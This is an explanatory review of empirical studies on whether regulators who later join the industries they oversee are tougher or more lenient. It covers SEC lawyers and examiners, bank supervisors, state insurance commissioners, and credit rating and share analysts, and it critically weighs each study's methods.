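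Yang's results for the period after reviewers moved to industry give this reply some support. When a company employed people with more experience as FDA reviewers, its later drugs had fewer adverse events and were more likely to win approval at the first attempt. The improvement in safety was associated with former junior reviewers, which suggests they brought technical skill. Former senior reviewers were associated with more first-time approvals but no clear gain in safety. They may have known how to prepare a better application or had influence over former colleagues. Yang found no evidence of such influence, but had asked the FDA for records of its meetings with companies and learned that they were not public.

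## SEC lawyers who left compared with those who stayed

Court records of SEC lawsuits against companies name the agency's lawyers, so researchers can link individual lawyers to outcomes, which they could hardly do for drugs reviewed by teams of six. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) compared the lawsuits of SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms with those of lawyers who did not. The details are in their 2014 manuscript, which set out the rent-seeking and human capital hypotheses.

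### How the comparison worked

SEC investigators begin a case with informal and then formal inquiries, without publishing the company's name. If the agency decides to bring charges, lawyers from a separate trial unit take over, often with a few of the investigators. The SEC can take the case to an administrative judge, sue in federal court or do both. It can also refer the matter to the Department of Justice for criminal prosecution. The study covers only federal lawsuits because only the federal court records list the SEC's lawyers.

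deHaan and colleagues began with 865 enforcement actions over false company accounts. After removing those that were too old, never reached a federal court or lacked data, they had 284 lawsuits from 1990 to 2007, which 336 SEC lawyers had worked on. They traced these lawyers through legal directories, web searches and the letters that former staff must send the SEC when they represent a client before it. By the end of the search, 196 of the lawyers (58 per cent) were still at the SEC, 103 (31 per cent) had left for private law firms and 37 (11 per cent) had left for other employers. The study treats the 103 as leavers and everyone else as a stayer.

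deHaan and colleagues measure toughness in three ways. The first is the money the SEC obtained, which had a median of $84,000 but a mean of $5.8 million because a few sums were very large. The second is whether a criminal case accompanied the lawsuit, which happened 45 per cent of the time. The third is whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive, which it did 54 per cent of the time. Individuals tend to fight such charges harder than companies do, and a lawyer who brings them risks offending people who could affect her career. The study does not count victories, because 93 per cent of the cases settled and a settlement can mean that either side gave way.

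DeHaan and colleagues tested whether a future job matters most when the employer has the most use for SEC experience. They scored each lawyer who left by how often her new firm had defended clients in the 284 lawsuits. Latham & Watkins had done so six times, so a lawyer who went there scored six, and lawyers who stayed at the SEC scored zero. They then estimated how each outcome varied with this score, holding constant factors such as the company's size, the fall in its share price when the misconduct came to light, press coverage, and the lawyer's education and experience.

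### Tougher records among those who joined SEC specialists

The raw figures below count each lawyer once for every case she worked on.

| | Stayers | All leavers | Leavers who scored four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of observations | 478 | 188 | 33 |
| Criminal case alongside the lawsuit | 42% | 51% | 63% |
| Chief executive charged | 52% | 60% | 82% |
| Lawyer has an elite degree | 17% | 36% | 42% |

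Leavers look tougher than stayers in the unadjusted figures, but they handled different cases. They sued smaller companies that were more likely to fail, for example. After deHaan and colleagues adjusted for such differences, leavers as a whole were no more likely than stayers to charge a chief executive or to have a parallel criminal case. They did obtain more money in cases where the SEC obtained any.

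The gap was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often oppose the SEC. A one-unit rise in specialization was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, again only in cases with some damages. It was also associated with a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The last result is the least secure, since a link that strong would appear by chance about six times in a hundred if there were no real link. deHaan and colleagues conclude that their evidence mostly supports the human capital hypothesis.

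The 28 per cent figure may overstate how much damages rise with one more case. deHaan and colleagues describe the one-unit rise as a move from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile, which among leavers is from one case to two. But their equations use the logarithm of the score, and a one-unit rise in a logarithm means multiplying the underlying number by about 2.7. If they added one to each score before taking the logarithm, as researchers usually do when some scores are zero, going from one case to two would raise damages by about 12 per cent.

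The study also provides little evidence about favours to a particular employer, because no lawyer in the sample joined a law firm that she had opposed in court. Four joined a firm that at some time defended a case alongside a firm they had opposed, but in three of those instances the two firms worked together only after the lawyer had left the SEC.

### Where the pattern weakened

deHaan and colleagues looked for leniency in situations where the temptation should be strongest. They found some among lawyers at the SEC's Washington headquarters, who have better access to senior officials and so more chance to build useful connections. Elsewhere, lawyers who went on to more specialized firms had been more likely to have criminal cases alongside their lawsuits. In Washington this link vanished. These lawyers were therefore about as tough as their Washington colleagues on this measure, not clearly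 softer, and the other two measures showed no such difference.

Another exception is that the SEC obtained lower damages when the firms defending a case employed more former SEC lawyers. It was no less likely to charge the chief executive, and criminal cases were no less common. The SEC's lawyers may have been lenient with former colleagues, or those colleagues may have known better than other lawyers what the agency would accept.

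Leavers were also less likely to have charged a chief executive in cases that ended within a year of their departure. A lawyer courting an employer might avoid such a charge, but a lawyer who already has an offer or an established reputation also has less reason to work hard. Only 15 leavers had cases both in their last year and earlier, and their results in the two periods did not differ reliably. With so few people, the comparison could easily miss a real change.

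Some of these results may be coincidences. deHaan and colleagues checked five such situations against three outcomes each, and one or two of those 15 checks would pass their loosest statistical test by chance. The findings on former colleagues and on the last year are stronger than the finding on Washington. In the remaining checks, younger lawyers behaved no differently from older ones, and lawyers bound for specialist firms were, if anything, tougher on local companies.

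### Ability or effort

Greater ability could also explain the tougher records, as in Bond and Glode's model, and the high share of elite degrees among leavers is consistent with this. deHaan and colleagues reply that if ability explained everything, all the best lawyers who left should have tough records, yet the difference appears mainly among those who joined specialist firms. But specialist firms may hire the best of the leavers, which weakens this reply. When the researchers ranked employers by prestige instead of specialization, lawyers who had joined more prestigious firms also had more criminal cases and more charges against chief executives, as would happen if the most sought-after firms chose the most able people.

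The researchers also estimated each lawyer's probability of leaving from her education, office, experience and past cases, and then compared lawyers while holding that probability constant. The main results hardly changed. But this method adjusts only for traits in the records, which don't include negotiating skill, for example. The researchers also could not use fixed effects to remove each lawyer's constant traits, because 197 of the 336 lawyers appear in only one case.

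They also argue that the distinction may not matter for policy, since the SEC gets tougher results from these lawyers either way. That is a fair answer to the charge that leavers do their jobs badly, but the distinction still matters for deciding whether to restrict later jobs. If the prospect of a job makes lawyers work harder, the SEC would lose some of that effort under a restriction. If leavers are just more capable, a restriction might keep some of them at the agency longer, though it might also deter others from joining.

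### POGO's objections

POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) criticized an earlier draft of the study. Robert Khuzami, who ran SEC enforcement until early 2013, had cited the draft as proof that the harm from the revolving door was a "myth".

POGO first objected to how the study sorted people. Staff who left SEC investigation and examination jobs in 2010 had been there for 13.5 years on average, so some of the people counted as stayers were probably "revolvers in waiting". Lawyers who took jobs inside banks or other regulated companies also counted as stayers, even if they went on to defend those companies against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues later reported that counting everyone who had left as a leaver made little difference. That addresses the lawyers inside companies, but not the people who had yet to leave. Putting future leavers among the stayers makes the two groups look more alike,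 so it could hide either toughness or leniency among leavers, but it would not by itself make lenient leavers look tough.

A more basic objection is that the revolving door might make all SEC lawyers more lenient, which a comparison of leavers with stayers cannot detect. In the draft that POGO read, the SEC had recovered on average 0.4 per cent of shareholders' estimated losses, and had obtained no money in 30 per cent of cases. These low recoveries are poor evidence of leniency, however, because, as deHaan and colleagues point out, the SEC has no mandate to recover investors' losses and may forgo a penalty that would hurt the same shareholders again.

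POGO also thought that leavers got credit for pursuing easy targets. One of the chief executives they charged ran Daisytek, a Texas distributor of office and computer supplies, and suing him probably carried less career risk than suing the head of a Wall Street bank. The study adjusts for company size, but its cases end in 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, and cover only false accounts, which make up about a third of the SEC's civil cases. The study leaves out prominent actions against financial firms over biased investment research, auction rate securities and rigged bids for municipal bonds.

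The cases the SEC never brought are a bigger gap. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, had used what a former employee called an "accounting gimmick" to temporarily take billions of dollars in assets off its balance sheet. By early 2013, the SEC had charged nobody there. Budget limits, doubts about the evidence, or a lawyer's hopes of a future job could explain such a decision. POGO had earlier cited findings by the SEC's inspector general that the revolving door appeared to have helped hold off action in some cases, including the Stanford fraud.

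deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this indirectly. When a scandal gets heavy press coverage, the SEC has little choice but to act, so a lenient lawyer could help the company only by softening the charges or penalties. If leniency normally took the form of dropping cases, then lawyers bound for specialist firms should look softer in the most publicized ones. They did not. The test is ingenious but limited, because most of the lawyers in the sample seem to come from the trial unit, which takes over after the SEC has decided to bring charges. The study therefore reveals little about the investigators who can let a case die.

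Khuzami's defence of his staff raises a problem for the study he cited. He wrote that teams of lawyers recommend each case and several layers of officials review it, so one person can hardly sway the result. POGO pointed out that, if so, a case's outcome is weak evidence of any one lawyer's motives. deHaan and colleagues answer that if trial lawyers have no influence over outcomes, there is no reason to worry about their later jobs. Khuzami went on to join Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that represents clients before the SEC, for more than $5 million a year, according to a press report cited in POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*.

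POGO argued that the revolving door's effect on the SEC's culture is too subtle to measure by comparing lawyers who left with those who stayed, and it offered no comparison of its own. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) described the research on whether staff departures had weakened the SEC as "inconclusive".

### Former SEC lawyers who negotiate with the agency

Most of the SEC's dealings with companies never reach a court. By law, the agency must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. If the staff think a filing needs improvement, they send the company a comment letter. The company may then have to amend the filing, or it may persuade the SEC to accept a change in future filings instead. Many companies bring in outside lawyers for these exchanges, and some of those lawyers used to work at the SEC.

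Shen and Tan (2018), in *Individual Lawyers, the SEC Revolving Door, and Comment Letters*, examined 2,288 comment-letter exchanges that began between 2005 and 2012. A former SEC lawyer took part in 7.6 per cent of them. Companies that hired such lawyers were larger and more likely to face questions about their accounts, so Shen and Tan matched these exchanges with similar ones that involved other lawyers. Exchanges involving a former SEC lawyer had more negotiation and led to fewer amendments. The individual lawyer mattered more than the law firm.

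In a later version with 1,384 lawyers and exchanges up to 2016, the odds of an amendment were about 32 per cent lower when a former SEC lawyer took part. If 20 in 100 companies with other lawyers had to amend, about 15 in 100 with a former SEC lawyer would. The client's shares also did 3.9 percentage points better after the letter. These effects came from lawyers who had left the SEC more recently.

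Lawyers who had left recently may have had more influence because they still had friends at the SEC. But their knowledge of how the agency works was also fresher, so the timing doesn't show whether influence or skill made the difference. The 2018 draft also found that, over the next two years, clients of former SEC lawyers had no more restatements (corrections of published accounts), lawsuits or further comment letters than other companies. Shen and Tan suggest that the lawyers' influence lasted, but the missing amendments may never have been needed.

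This evidence concerns what lawyers do after they leave the SEC. It shows what a client may gain by hiring them, but it cannot show that they were lenient while they worked there. If the client gains from their contacts at the agency, SEC lawyers have a reason to stay on good terms with colleagues, but not necessarily to be lenient with companies.

### Reviewing the clients of a former employer

Movement into the SEC can also affect these reviews. Many of the examiners who read companies' filings are accountants, and most of them once worked for Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, the four firms that audit most listed companies. An examiner may therefore review accounts that her old firm approved.

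Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, used freedom of information requests to learn where more than 250 SEC accountants had worked, and linked the accountants to over 19,000 reviews. They tested who missed errors by looking at accounts that companies later corrected, since these must have contained an error when the SEC reviewed them. Teams with an examiner who had worked at the company's audit firm were about 30 per cent less likely to catch the error.

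The examiners with a connection asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that later proved wrong. When they asked about those parts, their questions were less likely to lead to a correction, and they challenged the company's answers less. This measure is better than damages or the number of charges because it identifies cases in which the reviewer should have found something, but it cannot include errors that nobody discovered.

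Hope of returning to the old firm probably does not explain the effect, which faded with time and was weaker among examiners who had worked elsewhere before joining the SEC. A wish to return would not obviously fade this way, and might grow stronger as an examiner prepared to leave. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, an article by Texas McCombs, at the researchers' university, attributes the change to the weakening of old professional identities. Shared training could produce the same pattern without loyalty, since an accountant may see nothing wrong with a method her old firm taught her.

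deHaan and colleagues had found no difference between SEC lawyers who came from law firms and those who did not. Their sample was much smaller, with 195 observations, and they compared lawyers' overall records. Kubic and colleagues looked at how examiners treated companies with a tie to one particular former employer, where a bias is easier to see.

The SEC restricts such reviews only during an examiner's first year. Kubic said in Texas McCombs' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* that a longer restriction could improve them, while Toynbee warned that the agency has few staff to spare and needs people who know the industry.

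### The law firms that SEC lawyers rarely join

American investors who lose money to fraud can sue the company themselves, usually as a group. The law firms that represent them, known as the plaintiffs' bar, recover about as much each year as the SEC does. These firms need many of the skills SEC lawyers have, and the best of them earn at least as much per lawyer as leading defence firms. SEC lawyers who want to keep pursuing corporate fraud might be expected to join these firms.

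SEC lawyers almost never leave to represent plaintiffs in private lawsuits. Platt found in *The Non-Revolving Door* that none of the ten leading plaintiffs' firms employed anyone with recent SEC experience to do this work. None of the SEC enforcement lawyers he identified from 2015 had left to do it, although many had joined defence firms and financial companies. Among the upper and middle managers of SEC enforcement in January 2020, 85 per cent had worked for defence firms and none for plaintiffs' firms. In some other fields, lawyers seem to move easily between government enforcement and private lawsuits.

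The employers SEC lawyers need to impress are therefore mostly defence firms. These firms may well respect a tough opponent, as the human capital hypothesis requires, but they have no reason to reward her for everything that would help investors. For instance, a reputation for winning hard cases could help her career, but supporting stricter rules might not.

Platt offers two troubling explanations for the pattern. SEC lawyers may have absorbed defence lawyers' low opinion of investors' lawsuits, which would be a form of cultural capture. Or the most valuable thing they can offer an employer may be their connections inside the agency, which are of little use to a firm that sues companies in court. A less worrying version of the second explanation is that they offer knowledge of how SEC officials think, which is most useful to firms that deal with the agency.

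Platt also found a steady flow of SEC lawyers to firms that represent whistleblowers. These firms act against companies, so SEC lawyers do not seem to avoid such work altogether. But whistleblowers' lawyers also deal with the SEC, so contacts or inside knowledge would be valuable to them too.

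## Bank examiners and insurance commissioners

American bank examiners grade each bank from 1 (few or no concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns). The grades are confidential, so outside researchers usually can't compare an examiner's grades with the job she took later. But they can see how many people join and leave the agencies, and whether those numbers change when enforcement is strict. Departures should fall in strict periods if banks avoid hiring people from an agency that has been tough on them, and rise if strict enforcement makes regulatory experience more valuable.

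### Counting moves in and out

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, ran this test on career histories that regulators had posted online. After removing duplicates, they had histories for 34,064 people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, another federal bank regulator or a state banking department. For comparison, they collected the same number of histories from people who had worked at the same private firms but never for a regulator.

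The researchers recorded whether each person was in regulation, in the private sector, studying or unemployed in each year from 1988 to 2013. A move from a private job one year to a regulatory job the next counted as an inflow, and the opposite move counted as an outflow. They expressed both as a share of everyone in the sample with an active career that year. Young people are more likely to post a career history and retired people rarely do, so the researchers used fixed effects for each person and allowed for a trend over time.

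Moves in both directions totalled about 9 per cent a year. About 20 per cent of the comparison group changed jobs each year, so regulators were less mobile than people in the private sector.

The business cycle explains part of the movement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, about 3 per cent of the sample moved into regulation each year, whether or not the economy was in recession. Outflows averaged about 3.5 per cent in the 1990s outside recessions and dropped by more than a percentage point around recessions. After the crisis, inflows rose sharply, probably because agencies needed more staff to apply new rules. People were also more likely to move into regulation, and less likely to leave it, in states where banks were unprofitable or failing.

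### Departures when enforcement is strict

To measure enforcement, Lucca and colleagues counted the most severe public orders that each federal agency issued in each state and year. These included cease-and-desist orders, restrictions on banks with too little capital and withdrawals of deposit insurance. An increase of about seven orders was associated with a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the share of people entering regulation, which averaged about 4 per cent, and 0.3 points in the share leaving it, which averaged about 3 per cent. These associations were only slightly smaller when the researchers compared agencies and states within the same year, so national economic conditions cannot explain them.

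Departures rose when enforcement was strict, which Lucca and colleagues consider inconsistent with the rent-seeking, or "quid pro quo," hypothesis. They instead propose "regulatory schooling," an idea suggested by their journal's editor. Under this explanation, people join an agency to learn new rules, then leave for banks that need someone who understands them. This is a version of the human capital hypothesis in which an assessor's market value depends on the rules as well as her ability.

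Only the outflow result is evidence against a quid pro quo, and it is much smaller than the inflow result. Inflows may have surged simply because agencies recruit when banks are in trouble.

### Favours that job flows can hide

Departures can rise with enforcement even if every examiner who leaves has done her next employer a favour. Suppose an agency issues 10 orders in a quiet year and 3 examiners leave for banks. In a strict year it issues 40 orders and 4 examiners leave, but each of the 4 had spared her future employer an order. The agency should have issued 44 orders, yet orders and departures still rise together. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve" and accept that it can't rule out distortions of this kind.

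They also count a move to any private employer as an outflow, not just a move to a bank, and their sample includes agency staff who never examined a bank.

The number of orders is also an imperfect measure of strictness, because agencies issue more of them when more banks are in trouble. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) used the Federal Reserve's confidential ratings of 2,593 companies that own banks. They predicted each rating from earlier ratings, accounts and market data, then measured how far the examiner's rating differed from the prediction. Examiners were most lenient by this measure during the 2008 crisis and toughest in 2014. Agencies may therefore issue many orders in a year when examiners are lenient relative to the banks' poor condition.

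Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that some examiners were persistently tougher than others. A rating one grade tougher than predicted reduced the banking company's assets by 5.9 per cent. Unexpectedly lenient ratings were associated with more bad loans later. If researchers could link these ratings to examiners' later jobs, they could check whether an examiner was more lenient with the bank that later hired her than with other banks in similar condition.

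Even if regulatory schooling is the right explanation, it isn't necessarily good for the public. If a two-page rule and a 200-page rule would protect depositors equally well, a regulator who hopes to work for a bank has a reason to prefer the longer one, because banks will pay more for someone who understands it. Lucca and colleagues recognize this danger but could not test for it, because they measured enforcement orders, not the complexity of rules.

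### Keeping experienced staff

Lucca and colleagues also found that people were spending less time in regulation. The share who stayed for at least three years fell from about 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 to 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. These figures are estimates from a straight line fitted to everyone who started between 1988 and 2010. A similar line for stays of at least five years falls from about 65 to 49 per cent.

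Part of the decline may come from how people write their career histories. Someone describing her career in 2013 might leave out a one-year job from 1988 but include one from 2008. The difference between people with more and less education is harder to explain this way. Those with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than others, a large gap when the median stay was six years.

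Lucca and colleagues warn that tighter restrictions on later jobs, beyond the existing one-year rule for senior bank examiners, could make it harder to recruit and keep able staff. Legal History Blog (2023) describes a paper on the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the United States had many small banks but few well-trained bankers. Supervisors at the time complained about losing experienced examiners, but they also thought the high turnover benefited the banking system. The promise of a later career helped them recruit competent people at low pay.

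### What happens after a bank hires a former regulator

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, used the careers of senior executives at American financial firms from 2001 to 2015 to test three explanations for why banks hire former regulators. If banks hire them for their skill, the banks should become better run. If the job is a reward for leniency, the bank should have faced less enforcement before the hire. If the bank is buying influence, it should face less enforcement afterwards.

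A firm's share price became steadier in the quarter after it hired someone from its own regulator, with firm-specific swings shrinking by about 7.5 per cent of their average size. Firms also borrowed less relative to their assets, and those with former regulators were more likely to have a chief risk officer. Most of these effects were stronger for hires from agencies that monitor banks' safety than for hires from agencies that police markets, such as the SEC.

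A firm that has already decided to take fewer risks might hire a former regulator as part of that plan, so the hire need not have caused the fall in risk. Shive and Forster accept this and suggest that the regulator may have asked for the change. They did not find the same fall when firms hired executives without regulatory experience, or people from agencies that did not regulate them. Risk also did not fall when a firm's chief executive was elected to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank, which gives the executive regulatory experience without the firm hiring anyone. The fall in risk therefore seems to depend on a firm's decision to hire someone who knows its regulator.

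Shive and Forster found little sign of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. They could see only public actions, so they would have missed any favour in a confidential rating. By contrast, *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) cites a finding by Emery and Faccio (2020) that companies that hire former federal regulators receive lower fines but commit more wrongdoing.

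### Bankers who become supervisors

Movement from banks to their supervisors is common in Europe. *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2026) traces the careers of 185 executives who sat on the boards of 13 national supervisors between 2002 and 2019. Almost 40 per cent had worked in finance. Of the 41 executives with a finance background who were appointed during the period and had left by 2019, 23 took their next job at a private financial firm, but only one returned to the same bank.

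Colonnello and colleagues looked at banks' share prices when a supervisor announced a new board member. Appointing someone from finance generally had no effect. But in 19 cases, the new member had once worked for a bank that the supervisor oversaw, and that bank's shares rose briefly. Investors may have expected favourable treatment or more competent supervision. The first explanation fits better, because competence should have helped other banks too. However, the study measures investors' expectations, not what the supervisors later did. Over longer periods, the researchers found little connection between supervisors' finance backgrounds and banks' capital or growth, though these estimates were imprecise.

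### Insurance commissioners who later join insurers

Each US state has an insurance commissioner who oversees insurers' finances. Tenekedjieva could link these commissioners' later jobs to their conduct in office, which Lucca and colleagues could not do for bank regulators. Of the 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018, 37 per cent later worked in the insurance industry and 28 per cent joined it within a year of leaving office. The trade publication InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Switching Sides* that 24 of the 50 commissioners in office a decade earlier had gone directly into the industry.

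Tenekedjieva measured strictness mainly by financial exams, in which auditors check whether an insurer's accounts are accurate and whether it can pay its customers. Each insurer should have an exam at least once every five years, but the commissioner can order one sooner and decides what the insurer must do afterwards. An exam takes about eight months on average, and the insurer pays for it. The worst outcomes include a restatement, in which the insurer must correct its published accounts, and a state takeover. The insurer's home state carries out almost all exams, and other states usually accept the results, so one lenient commissioner can affect customers across the country.

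Her basic comparison takes the form

Y = βL + γX + state + year + ε

Y is the number of exams a state completes in a year, and L is 1 if the commissioner later works in the insurance industry (a leaver) and 0 otherwise. X includes the number of insurers in the state, the department's budget and staff, and whether the commissioner came from the industry. The state and year terms are fixed effects, so the comparison is mainly between leavers and stayers in the same state. If β is negative, leavers order fewer exams. For individual exams, she also adjusted for the insurer's size and financial health.

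| Measure | Average | Difference under leavers |
|---|---|---|
| Exams completed per state each year | 30 | About 9% fewer |
| Chance that an insurer has an early exam in a given year | 11% | 1.5 points lower |
| Share of exams that lead to a restatement | 34% | 2.4 points lower |
| Suspensions of an insurer's licence per state each year | 3.5 | 25% fewer |
| Court or state action against a failing insurer, per state each year | 0.7 | 58% fewer |

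Tenekedjieva found that leavers were less likely than stayers to order an early exam when an insurer's capital fell. This is evidence against the explanation that leavers ordered fewer exams because they were better at choosing which insurers to examine. They also did not make up for fewer exams with harsher results. For insurers about as large as those that hired former commissioners, leavers' exams were 10 per cent less likely to lead to a restatement. The gap was larger for these insurers, as the rent-seeking hypothesis predicts, though size is only a rough guide to who might hire a commissioner.

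Leavers ordered more exams in their last year in office, reaching the same rate as stayers, but these exams were no more likely to end badly for the insurer. Tenekedjieva suggests that they served as job interviews, in which the insurer got an easy exam and the commissioner met a possible employer. Commissioners might also want to clear a backlog before leaving, but that would not explain why future industry employees increased their exams more than others did.

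The consequences for customers are less certain. Tenekedjieva estimates that they may overpay by up to $27 billion a year because lenient commissioners require too few restatements. She bases this on the fall in an insurer's sales after a restatement. But customers who avoid that insurer may buy similar cover elsewhere, so its lost sales don't measure how much customers overpaid. Grace and Phillips (2008) measured car insurance prices directly in *Regulator Performance, Regulatory Environment and Outcomes*. In states that regulated prices, they found slightly higher prices under commissioners who later joined the industry.

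### When states restricted later jobs

Some commissioners may be lenient because they already sympathize with insurers, and may join the industry for the same reason. A governor who favours business could appoint such a person, and state fixed effects would not control for this because governors change. Tenekedjieva used 14 changes in the law across 12 states between 2000 and 2017 to address this selection effect. All but one tightened the rules, mostly by stopping former officials from lobbying, representing others before their old department or helping firms they had regulated. The laws covered broad groups of officials, so legislators probably did not pass them in response to the behaviour of insurance commissioners.

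If leavers were lenient only because of their beliefs, restricting their later jobs should not have changed their conduct. Tenekedjieva tested this with difference-in-differences, using stayers as the comparison group. After the laws became stricter, leavers ordered more exams relative to stayers. Their exams of large insurers had been 4.1 percentage points less likely to lead to a restatement before the change, and were 1.5 points more likely afterwards. Stayers' results with these insurers did not change. The gap had not been closing before the laws changed.

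This is stronger evidence for career incentives than the basic comparison, but a new law may also change which commissioners leave for the industry. If it discourages those whom insurers would have hired for their contacts, the remaining leavers may be those hired for their expertise, who were stricter all along. Leavers would then look tougher after the law even if no commissioner had changed her behaviour. Tenekedjieva partly guards against this by also examining commissioners who she predicted would join the industry, whether or not they did. Only 12 states changed their laws, though, so a few unusual commissioners could still affect the result.

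### Why the findings might differ

Tenekedjieva suggests that commissioners look softer than other financial regulators because they work for states. Evidence from banking gives this some support. Federal and state examiners take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule, and Seru found that federal examiners were more likely to downgrade a bank, according to a Hoover Institution summary of his talk. But Lucca and colleagues cite research showing that state bank regulators moved to the private sector more often when they had given harsher ratings, so working for a state can't be the whole explanation.

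The kind of job on offer may matter more. Among former commissioners whose industry jobs Tenekedjieva could classify, 54 per cent had roles that involved dealing with government. An insurer that wants someone with contacts and goodwill has less reason to value a tough record than a bank that wants someone who understands capital rules. Job-flow data could also have missed the kind of leniency that Tenekedjieva found.

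Newer research on federal regulators is divided too. Duchin and colleagues found that revolving-door officials are stricter enforcers. These officials also handle more complex rules, as regulatory schooling would predict. But Charles-Cadogan reports that Kalmenovitz and colleagues, who studied federal employees, found that revolving-door regulators started fewer enforcement actions and issued rules that cost less to comply with. One possible reason for the difference is that the officials in the first study often moved between government and industry several times. Some of their strictness may come from what they had already learned in industry rather than from a wish to impress their next employer.

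## Credit rating analysts who join the issuers and banks they rated

Moody's, one of the largest credit rating agencies, has 21 grades from Aaa (the safest) down to C, and each step is called a notch. The issuer, the organization that borrows by selling a bond, usually pays for the rating.

A committee makes the final rating decision at Moody's, but the lead analyst has much influence over it. According to *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2017), she meets the customer, asks for information, analyses it with colleagues and proposes a rating. She then defends the proposal before the committee, whose members she helps to choose. Kempf cites an estimate by Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016) that individual analysts account for 30 per cent of the variation in a company's ratings.

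Many borrowers have ratings from two or more agencies, so researchers can compare two assessors' opinions of the same borrower at the same time, which they can rarely do for lawsuits or drug reviews.

### Two agencies and one borrower

Nobody knows the correct rating on the day an agency issues it, but a change in the borrower's finances should affect every agency's opinion. Suppose two agencies give a company the same rating. A year later, the agency whose analyst is about to join the company has raised its rating by three notches, while the other agency has raised its rating by one. Better finances can explain one notch, leaving two unexplained.

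In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. According to Kempf, they used the reports of such moves that American agencies have had to publish since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. They used difference-in-differences to compare the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. They found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no sign that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies.

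General leniency can't explain the result, because an analyst who had become more lenient would have raised her other ratings too. She could still have had an honestly high opinion of the company, but Cornaggia and colleagues found some evidence that this opinion wasn't based on a real strength the other agency had missed. They compared the ratings with market-based measures of each company's credit quality and found that the inflated ratings had become less informative. Noticing a real strength should have made them more informative. The analyst may still have made an honest mistake, since someone who has followed a company for years may have grown too fond of it.

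If the analyst at the benchmark agency also hopes to work for the company, both ratings may be too high, and the gap between them will understate the leniency. The study also does not cover analysts who went easy on a company that never hired them.

### Share analysts in their last year

Analysts who follow company shares for brokers and investment banks publish profit forecasts, target prices and recommendations to buy or sell. Several analysts usually cover the same company, so they too can be compared with one another. In *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, Lourie (2014) examined analysts who went to work for a company they had covered. In the year before the move, they became more optimistic than other analysts about their future employer, and more pessimistic about other companies.

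The analysts' pessimism about rival companies makes it harder to argue that they were simply optimistic by temperament. It might have been a further favour to the company they later joined, because a company looks better when its rivals look worse. But an analyst who sincerely believed that the company would outperform its rivals would make the same judgements, and would have a good reason to want to work there.

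The rules at the time required analysts to disclose any "actual, material conflict of interests" in their reports. Lourie read hundreds of reports by analysts who later joined a company they covered and found no disclosures. He knew of only one case in which a regulator had punished such an analyst, who had not mentioned in her reports that the company had interviewed her. Some of the others may have only hoped for a job when they wrote, and so had nothing definite to disclose. In that case, a disclosure rule would miss much of the behaviour that Lourie found.

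Kempf cites a study by Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2015) that also covers companies that might never hire the analyst. They looked at analysts who forecast banks' profits. Analysts tend to be optimistic early in the year and pessimistic near the end, and this pattern was stronger when the bank was a potential future employer. The pattern suits a bank's managers, who can beat a low forecast when they announce the year's results.

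### Moody's analysts who went to investment banks

These studies begin with analysts who joined a company they had judged. Many analysts join one they have not judged recently, and the prospect of such a job might affect them differently. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, studied both kinds of move among analysts who rated securitized products. A bank makes such a product by pooling loans, such as mortgages or student debts, and selling investors claims on the repayments. It divides each deal into tranches, slices that carry different risks and get separate ratings. The investment bank that arranges and sells the deal is the underwriter.

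Kempf found the names of Moody's analysts in the agency's press releases and traced 245 of them, mostly on LinkedIn. She linked them to 24,406 ratings of tranches issued between 2000 and 2009. About 27 per cent of the analysts went straight from Moody's to one of 20 leading investment banks, 38 per cent went to other employers and 34 per cent were still at Moody's at the end of 2015. Those who joined the banks had spent an average of 3.5 years at Moody's. They tended to have less work experience than their colleagues and no postgraduate degree.

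She measured accuracy by how well a rating lasted. A separate team at Moody's monitors ratings after the original analyst has finished, and changes those that no longer fit. For each analyst, type of loan and half-year, the measure is

inaccuracy = average of |rating three years later − original rating|

The vertical bars mean that a rating two notches too low counts as the same error as one two notches too high. An analyst therefore cannot score well just by being harsh, whereas a regulator can when researchers measure toughness by the size of fines. Unpredictable events can also make a rating wrong. Kempf reduced this problem by comparing analysts who rated the same type of product in the same half-year, and by adjusting for features such as deal size and the borrowers' credit scores.

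Banks preferred the more accurate analysts. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than her peers was 5.5 percentage points more likely to join a leading bank by the end of the next half-year, an increase of 78 per cent over the average chance of 7 per cent. When Kempf counted bank jobs taken at any later date, the increase was 33 per cent.

The 78 per cent figure is for a difference in accuracy of one standard deviation, or almost five notches, which is very large. The average rating moved by only 2.69 notches in three years, and more than half moved barely or not at all. Kempf's estimate implies that each notch of accuracy would raise an analyst's chance of a bank job by 1.1 percentage points. The most accurate quarter of analysts beat the least accurate quarter by a little over three notches, which would raise that chance by about 3.5 points, or half the average.

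A bank hiring an analyst cannot see errors that will come to light only three years later, but Kempf suggests that bankers can judge analysts by their preparation and the questions they ask, or hear about them from others in the business. Her results were also similar when she measured accuracy after one year.

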